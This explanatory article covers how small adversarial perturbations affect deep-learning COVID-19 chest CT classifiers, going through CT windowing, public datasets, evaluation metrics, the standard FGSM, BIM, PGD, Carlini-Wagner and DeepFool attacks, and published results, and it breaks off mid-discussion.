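# How small changes to chest CT images affect deep-learning COVID-19 classifiers

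## What does a COVID-19 classifier see in a chest CT, and how is a small change measured?

A COVID-19 CT classifier is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. It takes a chest image and classifies it as COVID-19 or not. The images come from computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to produce cross-sections of the body. Researchers began building these classifiers in early 2020, when hospitals were short of RT-PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. Some hospitals used CT to screen patients instead.

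Many of the classifiers scored well on test images, but researchers then found that a very slight change to an image could change a classifier's answer. An attacker can cause this by computing a faint pattern, called an adversarial perturbation, and adding it to the image. Ordinary causes such as scanner noise can also do it. Most of the experiments on COVID-19 CT date from 2020 to 2023. To judge whether the changes in them were small, a reader needs to know what the numbers in a CT image represent and how they are processed before they reach the network.

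### From the scanner to the network

During a CT scan, an X-ray tube rotates around the patient while detectors measure how much of the beam gets through. A computer then reconstructs the measurements from all angles into a stack of cross-sectional images, called slices, which together form a volume. Each pixel's value is an estimate of how strongly the tissue at that point absorbs X-rays. Reconstruction uses a filter called the kernel. A smooth kernel reduces noise but loses fine detail, and a sharp kernel keeps more detail but also more noise.

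CT scanners report absorption in Hounsfield units (HU). If μ is the absorption coefficient of the tissue, then

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air),

which puts water at 0 and air at −1000. Healthy lung is mostly air and lies somewhere around −850 HU. Muscle lies around 50 HU, and dense bone reaches many hundreds.

A full CT slice typically has 512 × 512 pixels and several thousand possible HU values, while an ordinary image file has 256 shades of grey. Software therefore picks out a range of HU values, the display window, and spreads the grey levels across it. A common lung window is 1,500 HU wide and centred on −600, so it runs from −1350 to 150. Anything below the window turns black and anything above it turns white. In between,

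grey level = 255 × (HU + 1350) / 1500, rounded to a whole number.

In the lung window, healthy lung at −850 HU becomes grey level 85, and a hazy patch at −600 HU becomes 128. The mediastinal window, which radiologists use for the heart and the tissue around it, is only about 400 HU wide and turns nearly all of the lung black. In *Toward Robust Diagnosis* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), one network graded disease severity correctly in 94.3% of lung-window images, but in only 26.2% of the same images in the mediastinal window.

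The last step is resizing. Most networks in these studies take images of 224 × 224 pixels, because they were designed for photographs of that size. Shrinking a slice from 512 × 512 to 224 × 224 leaves about a fifth of the pixels. *Deep Transfer Learning for COVID-19 Detection and Lesion Recognition Using Chest CT*, for example, converts slices from DICOM, the standard medical format, straight into 224 × 224 JPG files. Researchers also usually rescale the grey levels to run from 0 to 1 and copy the image into three channels, because networks made for photographs expect red, green and blue.

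### What the network should respond to

The two findings that matter most are ground-glass opacity, a hazy grey area where the lung has become denser, and consolidation, a denser area where fluid, cells or other material have filled the air spaces. *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images* (Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes how they change over the illness. Ground-glass opacity appears in the lower lobes in the first four days after symptoms begin. Consolidation also appears over the next four days and is the main finding from about day 9 to day 13. After two weeks the consolidation is slowly absorbed, while the ground-glass opacity remains.

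These signs are not unique to COVID-19. A senior radiologist in Wuhan told Yang, He and colleagues (*COVID-CT-Dataset*, 2020) that CT can show viral pneumonia but not which virus caused it. The radiologist considered CT useful for diagnosis during the outbreak only because most viral pneumonia then was COVID-19. *COVID-Nets* states that telling COVID-19 patients from healthy people on CT may be easy, while telling them from patients with other viral pneumonias is very hard. The difficulty of a classifier's task therefore depends heavily on who is in the "not COVID-19" group.

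Few research groups had enough COVID-19 scans in 2020 to train a large network from scratch, so most used transfer learning. They started with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, which also occur in CT. The researchers froze those layers, removed the final photograph-classifying layers, and trained a small replacement with two outputs. Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, did this with ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack* (2021) used VGG16 and Inception-v3, two other standard designs. The replacement in the VGG16 model had a single layer of 64 units before the output.

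This training teaches the network to use whatever separates the two groups of images, which need not be the lesions. Xiang and colleagues produced saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output. In one of their trained models, much of the saliency was on the spine, where COVID-19 is unlikely to appear.

### Three public datasets

Most of the attack experiments draw on three collections that researchers released in 2020.

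| Dataset | Images | People | Form | HU values kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT | 349 COVID-19, 397 other | 216 with COVID-19; published counts of the others disagree | Mostly figures from articles | No |
| SARS-CoV-2 (Brazil) | 1,252 COVID-19, 1,230 other | 60 and 60 | PNG files | No |
| MosMedData (Moscow) | 1,110 volumes | 1,110 | Volumes with every tenth slice | Yes |

Yang and colleagues made COVID-CT by going through 760 preprints, cutting out the CT figures and reading the captions to decide which showed COVID-19. The other images came from elsewhere, and the paper gives two totals for them, 397 and 463. The smaller total consists of 195 images from MedPix, an online teaching database, and 202 from articles in PubMed Central. The larger total also includes 36 from a lung cancer collection and 30 from the website Radiopaedia. The attack papers mostly use the smaller set.

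The number of people behind those negative images is much less clear. Yang and colleagues give 55, but the same breakdown lists 55 patients each for MedPix and PubMed Central. *Auto-Lesion Segmentation with a Novel Intensity Dark Channel Prior for COVID-19 Detection* (2023) gives 91. *COVID-Nets* gives 171, but its total of 337 patients doesn't match its own figures, since 216 and 171 make 387. It seems safest to treat the number as unknown.

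The Brazilian set comes from hospitals in São Paulo. Its negative patients had other lung diseases, which makes the task harder than separating COVID-19 patients from healthy people. *Cross-dataset domain adaptation for the classification COVID-19 using chest computed tomography images* (2023) describes the samples as printed CT images with no standard size or contrast. According to *MEDNC* (2023), the longest side of an image ranges from 104 to 416 pixels, so software has to enlarge some of them to fit the network's input. *A large dataset of real patients CT scans for COVID-19 identification* documents a later release with 4,173 images from 210 patients, 80 of them with infections confirmed by RT-PCR. Papers that cite "the SARS-CoV-2 dataset" may mean either version, and the image count is the quickest way to tell which.

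*MosMedData* (Morozov, Andreychenko and colleagues, 2020) is the only one of the three datasets that contains volumes. It has one study from each of 1,110 people, collected in Moscow in March and April 2020 and graded by how much of the lung was affected. The grades run from CT-0 (254 people, no signs of pneumonia) through CT-1 (684), CT-2 (125) and CT-3 (45) to CT-4 (2 people, at least three quarters of the lung involved). To save space, the dataset includes only every tenth slice, which widens the gap between slices from 0.8 mm to 8 mm (*CT-based COVID-19 Triage*, 2020).

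MosMedData's labels have a weakness because they grade how the lungs look. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) points out that CT-0 can include people who had COVID-19. CT-1 can also include people with typical symptoms but no signs on CT. Cutting the volumes into single slices adds another problem, because a slice from a patient with mild disease may contain no lesion. Only 50 of the studies have masks marking the lesions.

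Some collections are better documented. *COVID-CT-MD* (2020) has volumes from 171 COVID-19 patients, 60 patients with other pneumonia and 76 normal patients, and it records scanner settings such as tube voltage and slice thickness. *The STOIC Dataset*, from Grand Challenge, covers 10,735 patients with RT-PCR results, though only 2,000 scans are in the public training set.

### What an article figure loses

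After Yang and colleagues released COVID-CT, users wrote to them with concerns about image quality. When a CT slice goes into a paper, it loses its HU values, and its resolution and number of bits per pixel fall. The paper also shows only a few chosen slices from the scan. The reader usually doesn't know the display window either, so the same shade of grey can mean different densities in two figures. The images in COVID-CT range from 153 to 1,853 pixels in height.

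Yang and colleagues raised these concerns with their radiologist, who was not worried and told them that experienced radiologists can make a diagnosis from a smartphone photo of a scan. Networks may not share this ability, and the paper also tests one directly. The researchers trained DenseNet-169, another standard network, on three different sets of COVID-19 images and tested each version on original hospital CTs.

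- With 118 original slices it reached 69.8% accuracy.
- With 118 article figures it reached 57.8%.
- With all 349 article figures it reached 79.5%.

Each original slice was therefore more useful for training than each figure, but a larger number of figures made up for the difference. This is decent evidence that the figures are useful for training. It is weaker evidence of how well the network would work on other patients, because the COVID-19 half of the test set came from only 4 people. The negative half came almost entirely from a lung cancer collection, so a network could also have gained accuracy by using differences between the collections.

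### Why the number of patients matters

Neighbouring slices from one person look very similar. If a researcher shuffles all the slices and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set, the same people will end up in both. The Brazilian dataset has about 21 slices per patient, so the chance that a given test slice has no other slice from the same patient in the training set is around 0.2 to the power of 20, effectively zero. A network can then do well on the test by recognising people it saw in training.

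Parsarad and colleagues compared splitting by slice with splitting by patient, using the same networks and CT scans from 178 people with COVID-19 and 156 healthy people in Isfahan, Iran. COVID-Net, a network designed for the disease, reached 99% accuracy when they split by slice and 60% when they split by patient. A simple network with three convolutional layers fell from 99% to 58%, and VGG16 fell from 84% to 62%. Drops this large may not occur everywhere, since the same paper lists earlier work on a larger Chinese dataset that reached 95% with a split by patient. Still, high accuracy on slices from a random split is poor evidence that a network has learned to detect COVID-19, and a doubtful baseline for measuring how far an attack lowers performance. More recent work tends to be more careful. For example, *Synergistic fusion of a multilevel visual transformer in CNN* (2026) pooled 5,471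 scans from 2,789 people and kept each person's scans in a single subset.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Every test image falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are COVID-19 images that the classifier labels correctly, and false negatives (FN) are the COVID-19 images it misses. True negatives (TN) are other images that it labels correctly, and false positives (FP) are other images that it labels as COVID-19. The three standard measures follow from these counts:

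- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

*Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack* reports that VGG16 correctly labelled 60 of the 70 COVID-19 images and 66 of the 80 other images in a COVID-CT test set. That gives a sensitivity of 85.7%, a specificity of 82.5% and an accuracy of 84%. With only 70 COVID-19 images, one changed prediction among them moves the sensitivity by 1.4 percentage points.

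Accuracy on its own can mislead when the groups differ in size. In MosMedData, 856 of the 1,110 people have grades from CT-1 to CT-4, so a program that always answered "COVID-19" would be right 77% of the time with a specificity of zero. EfficientNetB0, one of the networks that Parsarad and colleagues trained, had an accuracy of 52% in the slice-wise test, even though its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

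Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the original images, and adversarial accuracy is its accuracy on the same images after an attack. Neither figure shows which kind of error has increased. An attack that makes the classifier miss COVID-19 lowers its sensitivity, and one that makes it label other patients as having COVID-19 lowers its specificity.

### How small is ε?

Researchers usually limit an adversarial perturbation by setting ε (epsilon), the most that any pixel may change. If x is the original image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and x′ is the altered image, then |x′ − x| ≤ ε must hold at every pixel. This doesn't limit how many pixels change, and an attack usually changes all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

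An ε value can be interpreted only if the pixel scale is known. Some software feeds images to the network on a scale from −1 to 1, where an ε of 0.01 is only 0.5% of the full range. In *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack*, ε usually lies between 0 and 1, which fits a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the conversions below assume that scale.

Multiplying ε by the width of the lung window, 1,500 HU, converts it to physical units. The window's 256 grey levels have 255 steps between them, so one step is 1500/255, or about 5.9 HU. The ε of 8/255 that Xiang and colleagues used is eight steps, or about 47 HU. An ε of 0.003 is 4.5 HU, which is less than one step.

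| ε | Grey levels | HU in a 1,500 HU window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 150 |

Experiments on COVID-19 CT have used every value in this table, and the largest is more than a hundred times the smallest. The two smallest are less than one grey level, which is the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. If an attacker adds 0.18 of a grey level to a pixel and saves the image as an 8-bit PNG, the software rounds the pixel back to its old value. It rounds a change of 0.77 up to a full level. The exact change reaches the classifier only if the attacker adds it after the software has opened the file and converted the pixels to decimal numbers.

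The conversion from grey levels to HU also depends on the width of the window. In a mediastinal window 400 HU wide, one grey level is about 1.6 HU, so an ε of 8/255 is about 13 HU.

If healthy lung lies near −850 HU and a patch of ground-glass opacity near −600 HU, a shift of 47 HU is about a fifth of the difference between them. The shift can also be compared with noise, the random variation that appears even when a scanner images a uniform object. Radiologists express noise as a standard deviation in HU. Chest CT at an ordinary dose has noise of roughly 10 to 20 HU with thick slices and a smooth kernel, and 50 HU or more with thin slices and a sharp kernel. These are general orders of magnitude, not measurements from the three datasets. By these figures, an ε of 0.003 is well below the noise in nearly any chest scan, while an ε of 8/255 is more than twice the noise of a smooth image and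 close to that of a sharp one.

The comparison needs one correction because resizing removes some of the noise before the network receives the image. When software shrinks a slice from 512 to 224 pixels across by averaging, each new pixel combines about five old ones. If the noise in those five were independent, its standard deviation would fall by a factor of about 2.3, from 50 HU to 22 HU. In real scans, neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, so the reduction is smaller. An attacker who alters the 224 × 224 image directly avoids this averaging, so a 47 HU change is larger relative to the noise in the resized image than in the original scan. Even a change the same size as the noise can have a different effect, because noise is random, while an attacker chooses whether each pixel gets brighter or darker.

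These HU figures strictly apply only to MosMedData, where the original values survive and the researcher chooses the window. For the COVID-CT images taken from article figures, nobody can recover the window, so 47 HU is only a rough guide to the size of an ε of 8/255. It is also only a rough guide for the Brazilian PNG files, which have no standard contrast.

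## Why can a change too faint to see reverse the answer?

A classifier that works despite ordinary scanner noise usually also works despite a smaller random change. Its answer can reverse when someone uses the classifier itself to calculate an equally small change, because the tiny effects of tens of thousands of pixel changes then add up in one direction.

### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest of the attacks that researchers later ran on COVID-19 CT classifiers. Its formula is

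x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

- x is the original image and x′ is the altered one.
- y is the correct label, for example "COVID-19".
- θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training has set.
- J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The usual choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 2.3 when p is 0.1.
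- ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one value for each pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
- sign turns each of those values into +1 or −1 and discards its size.
- ε is the perturbation size.

FGSM therefore brightens each pixel where brightening raises the loss and darkens the rest, all by the same amount. Training also uses gradients of the loss, but it holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss, while FGSM holds θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. FGSM can ignore the gradient's size because the limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so changing a less influential pixel by less than ε would not allow a larger change elsewhere.

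Calculating the change takes one backward pass through the network. In the 2014 paper, altering each pixel by about one grey level made GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, give a different answer.

### BIM and PGD: many small steps

The gradient is exact only for the image on which the software computed it. Once the pixels have moved, a different pattern of brightening and darkening may raise the loss faster. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again:

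x₀ = x, and xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y))).

Here α is the step size. Clip moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps every pixel between black and white. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε is 8 grey levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same step but usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image. The "projection" is the return to the allowed range, which for a per-pixel limit is the same as clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were close together, so the researchers concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than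 PGD, although they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a higher loss.

A test that uses only FGSM, which takes a single step, can make a classifier look more robust than it is. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks kept 56.1% accuracy on small photographs under FGSM, but 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. But the fine adjustments made by iterative methods are fragile. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that FGSM images survived being printed and photographed better.

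### Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool: the smallest change that works

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix ε in advance and raise the loss as far as that allows. The attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead looks for a small change that is just large enough. In its standard form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(z_y − z_other, −κ),

where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖² is the sum of its squared pixel values. The network's raw scores for the correct label and its strongest rival are z_y and z_other. While the classifier is still right, z_y is larger and the second term adds a penalty. The penalty stops falling once the classifier is wrong by a margin of κ. The software tries several values of the constant c and keeps the smallest change that worked.

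Some papers borrow only the second term of the Carlini-Wagner objective and minimise it with PGD under a fixed ε. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, as did Mądry and colleagues. A Carlini-Wagner result at a stated ε usually refers to this version, which no longer searches for the smallest change.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, relies on geometry. A classifier with two classes has a decision boundary, the set of images for which its score is exactly zero. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route from an image x₀ to the boundary has an exact formula:

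r = −f(x₀) · w / ‖w‖².

DeepFool approximates a deep network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the answer changes. It then makes the total change 2% larger to push the image across the boundary. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, but its changes were much smaller than FGSM's. If an image's size is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, the average DeepFool change for GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's size. FGSM needed a 4.7% change to fool the network on 90% of the images.

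### A linear example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, a positive score means COVID-19, and ε is 0.003.

An attacker who wants a lower score darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.003 × 0.001 = 0.000003. Over the whole image this adds up to

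50,176 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.15.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets 0.003 brighter or darker. About half the effects raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

√50,176 × 0.000003 = 224 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.0007.

The aimed change shifts the score 224 (√50,176) times as much as a typical random change. If the image's original score is 0.1, the aimed change takes it to −0.05 and reverses the answer. A random change would reverse the answer only if its effect fell about 150 standard deviations from the average. For random changes to typically shift the score by 0.15, each pixel would have to move by about 0.67, which is two-thirds of the way from black to white, or about 1,000 HU in the lung window.

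Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an aimed change of ε per pixel shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average weight size. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the shift from a random change grows only with the square root of n. In this example, DeepFool's approach gives the smallest change that works. Bringing a score of 0.1 down to zero takes a change of 0.1 / 50.176, or about 0.002, in each pixel, which is 3 HU, around half a grey level.

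The factor of 224 assumes that random changes are independent from pixel to pixel, which is not quite true of scanner noise. If the noise moved blocks of four pixels together, and the weights within each block had the same sign, the random shift would double, but the factor would still be more than 100.

### From the example to general classifiers

The same square root appears in formal results. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the random noise needed to change an answer is roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change, where d is the number of input values. It also shows that an attacker who can choose the worst change within a randomly selected 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as large as that minimum.

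Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, extended this line of work. The mathematician Desmond Higham is one of the authors. They begin with an image at distance s from a flat decision boundary and draw random changes evenly from a ball of radius r around it. The chance that one of these changes reverses the answer is at most

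½ · (1 − s²/r²)^(n/2).

For an image with 50,176 pixels, the bound is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ when the noise is ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change. It rises to about 0.3 only when the noise is 224 times as long.

In a basic model where the images vary too, each class's images come from one of two heavily overlapping balls, with a flat boundary running between them. As the number of dimensions grows, it becomes almost certain that the classifier labels a new image correctly, that a small aimed change can reverse the label, and that a random change of fixed total length won't. The proofs carry over to curved boundaries and other distributions, with bounds that depend on how steeply the boundary bends.

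They also constructed an exception in which typical images lie closer and closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows, and random noise keeps a constant chance of reversing the answer. This suggests that noise alone could change a COVID-19 classifier's label for borderline images.

### Aimed and shuffled changes in medical images

A fair test compares an adversarial pattern with random noise of exactly the same size. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) made this noise by shuffling the values of an FGSM pattern among the pixels. They used eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, not CT. They measured performance as AUC, the chance that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

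| Images | AUC, original | AUC, FGSM pattern | AUC, same pattern shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The ε here was 0.02 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the full grey scale. Bortsova and colleagues computed the patterns on a separate copy of the network with different parameters, so an attack computed on the network itself would probably have lowered its performance more. At three times this ε, shuffled FGSM patterns began to affect the results for the eye photographs, lowering the AUC to 0.73.

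*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) tested two networks on 200 chest X-rays by increasing random noise until the answer changed. This cut their accuracy from about 70% to about 30%, but the noise was easy to see in most of the altered images. Five gradient-based attacks reduced the same networks' accuracy to 1% or less, with changes that were much harder to see.

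### Where the linear picture fails

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, but that claim has not held up well. If a network were linear between the original image and the altered one, FGSM's single step would be the best possible change, so BIM and PGD could not improve on it. A larger ε would also do proportionally more harm. Kurakin and colleagues found instead that FGSM halved a network's accuracy on photographs at an ε of 2 grey levels, and that accuracy stayed roughly the same up to an ε of 32.

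Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this idea in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they apply one linear formula in one region of possible images and another in the next. The researchers computed every region that a straight line crosses between an image and its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a random line of the same length. Gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the line crossed as few as a fifth as many regions, so the more robust networks were also more linear. The networks tested were fairly small and classified handwritten digits and small photographs.

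The linear picture remains a reasonable guide for very small changes. Mądry and colleagues report that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD. The linear picture is less reliable for random noise. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of classes of small photographs with 3,072 input values, then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image. With changes up to ten times as long as the smallest attack they had found, about 41% of these images changed label at least once. Their upper bound for a flat boundary is about 1 in 5,000. Curved boundaries could explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that the attack missed the smallest change, so the noise was more than ten times the minimum.

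For two standard networks classifying ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 input values each, the same test changed the answer for only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images. The factor of 224 for a CT slice is therefore best treated as a rough guide, and real classifiers can be much more sensitive to noise than it suggests.

### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues argued that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of ordinary photographs. They attacked ResNet-50 networks trained on eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs, but not CT. With an ε of 1/255, the BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks each reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three. They said attacks on ordinary photographs often need an ε above 8/255.

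The comparison is uneven because the attacks on medical images could produce any wrong answer, while the figure for photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer. FGSM allows a closer comparison. At 1/255 it left 1.2% accuracy on the eye images, 1.9% on the X-rays and 30% on the skin images, while accuracy on Kurakin and colleagues' photographs fell to about half its original level at 2/255. Accuracy still fell further on the medical images, but the networks also differed, and small changes clearly reduce accuracy on photographs too. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the difference.

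Using saliency maps, Ma and colleagues found that the sensitive area was much larger in some medical images than in photographs. Tissue has fine texture almost everywhere, and a network may respond to texture unrelated to the disease. In the linear picture, more sensitive pixels mean a larger total shift. Xiang and colleagues found saliency on the spine in a COVID-19 model, which fits this explanation. However, the evidence is limited to maps for a few example images, and Ma and colleagues note that photographs can also have complex textures.

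Bortsova and colleagues list standardised image acquisition among the technical sources of vulnerability. Hospitals scan patients in much the same position and with similar settings. A network trained on such uniform images may not learn to ignore small variations, and a pattern that changes its answer on one image may do so on many. The results above give this explanation little support. The eye images came from a wide variety of imaging conditions, yet they were about as easy to attack as the chest X-rays. The article figures in COVID-CT are even less uniform, and attacks on classifiers trained on them have also succeeded.

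**Oversized networks.** Ma and colleagues considered the size of the network the main cause. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and they argued that it is far too complex for a choice between two diagnoses. They plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around photographs. But they used ResNet-50 for every medical dataset, so they never tested whether a smaller network would do better. Mądry and colleagues did vary the size, using handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better even with ordinary training. Small models can also be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although with a large ε of 0.25.

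Pretraining on ImageNet may affect a network's vulnerability separately from its size. Bortsova and colleagues computed attacks on one network and applied them to another of the same design. When both were pretrained on ImageNet, the AUC on eye images fell from 0.94 to 0.00. When both started from random parameters, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Chest X-rays showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but on lymph node tissue the pretrained networks were less affected. With only a tenth of the training data, which is closer to what most COVID-19 groups had in 2020, the pretrained networks did worse under attack on all three kinds of image. These experiments measure how well an attack carries over between networks, so they don't show that a pretrained network is easier to attack directly.

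A classifier could also be fragile because it relies on a weak cue in the training data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a case in which a linear classifier can separate two classes only by a slight difference in brightness. However well it is trained, a change about as faint as that difference is enough to make it misclassify an image. If a COVID-19 classifier has learned that article figures are on average one grey level darker than the images in a teaching database, moving every pixel by about one grey level could reverse its answer. This is an inference from the linear case, but it would apply to any dataset whose positive and negative images come from different sources, as they do in COVID-CT.

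## How small were the changes that broke COVID-19 CT classifiers?

Published results differ on how much a CT image has to change to break a COVID-19 classifier. In one experiment, a network lost more than half of its accuracy when each pixel changed by less than one grey level. In another, on the same public dataset, the network was hardly affected until people could see the change. Both experiments used FGSM, an attack that moves every pixel by ε in a single step, so the difference in their results needs explaining.

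### Less than one grey level

The smallest changes come from *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack*. The researchers trained VGG16 and Inception-v3 on about 80% of the COVID-CT images and tested them on the other 150. Each classifier labelled 126 correctly. The researchers then attacked both with FGSM at eleven values of ε, eight of which appear here.

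| ε | Grey levels | VGG16 accuracy | Inception-v3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.0003 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 63.3% |
| 0.0007 | 0.18 | 70.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 68.0% | 31.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.3% | 21.3% |

VGG16's accuracy fell to 36% at an ε of 0.003, a change smaller than ordinary scanner noise. At 0.01 it labelled only 2 of the 150 images correctly, while guessing would get about 75 right. The attack pushed almost every image to the wrong side of the decision boundary rather than just hiding information from the network.

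Inception-v3 was more fragile than VGG16 at first, but then stopped getting worse. At an ε of 0.0007, its accuracy had fallen to 40%, while VGG16's was still 71%. At every ε tested from 0.003 upwards, it still labelled exactly 32 images correctly. Rounding may explain this. The paper reports that the images Inception-v3 still labelled correctly at an ε of 0.002 had an average probability of 1.000000 for the correct class before the attack. Software keeps only a limited number of digits, and when a probability rounds to exactly 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero. FGSM then has no direction in which to move the pixels, so it leaves the image unchanged.

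Researchers call it gradient masking when an attack fails only because it gets no useful gradient. The term usually describes defences, but here the masking would be an accidental result of the arithmetic. If this explanation is right, the classifier's answers on the 32 images are not robust, and a Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the network's raw scores, would probably reverse many of them. Anyone with the code could check by counting the images that FGSM left unchanged. Accuracy also stopped falling in the paper's separate chest X-ray test, where Inception-v3 kept 30 of 54 images correct at every ε from 0.007 upwards.

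The researchers judged from example images, without testing radiologists, that people could see the noise at an ε of around 0.07 to 0.09. That is more than twenty times the 0.003 that broke VGG16.

### Six attacks on three networks

FGSM is the weakest of the common attacks, and stronger ones did more damage. Tripathi and Mishra (2020) mainly propose a defence in *Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation*, but they first attacked ordinary, undefended networks. Their dataset had 399 COVID-19 and 398 normal CT images. These counts match neither COVID-CT nor the Brazilian set, so the results can't be compared image for image with the others. They used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the images after training on the rest.

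| Attack | Settings | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.2% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.008 | 43.7% | 43.6% | 41.9% |
| BIM | ε = 8/255, ten steps of 1/255 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| DeepFool | 20 steps | 12.2% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 500 steps | 9.9% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| PGD | ε = 0.3, 40 steps of 4/255 | 48.2% | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| PGD, random start | same as PGD | 47.5% | 47.4% | 46.0% |

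FGSM halved the accuracy of all three networks with an ε of 0.008, which is two grey levels. BIM cut it to about 8%, but BIM used four times the ε as well as ten steps, so the table doesn't show how much of the further drop came from repeated steps and how much from the larger change. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack have no fixed ε, so the networks' accuracies under them show that the attacks worked but not how small the changes were.

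The PGD rows don't make sense. PGD without a random start is essentially BIM, and an ε of 0.3 allows every image that BIM could reach at 8/255, and many more. A working PGD attack should therefore have reduced accuracy to about 8% or less. It left accuracy at 48%, doing less damage than a single FGSM step of two grey levels.

The PGD attack probably changed the images by much less than its stated limit. An ε of 0.3 lets each pixel move by about 76 grey levels, which should be obvious, but Tripathi and Mishra describe the difference between a COVID-19 slice and its PGD version as invisible to humans. ResNet-18's COVID-19 probability for that slice fell from 0.85 to 0.41 after the attack. PGD was also weaker than BIM in their chest X-ray results, where ResNet-18 kept 54% under PGD and 9% under BIM in the two-class test, so the problem was not a single slip in the CT table. A wrong pixel scale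 for the whole experiment wouldn't explain it either, because that would have weakened BIM too.

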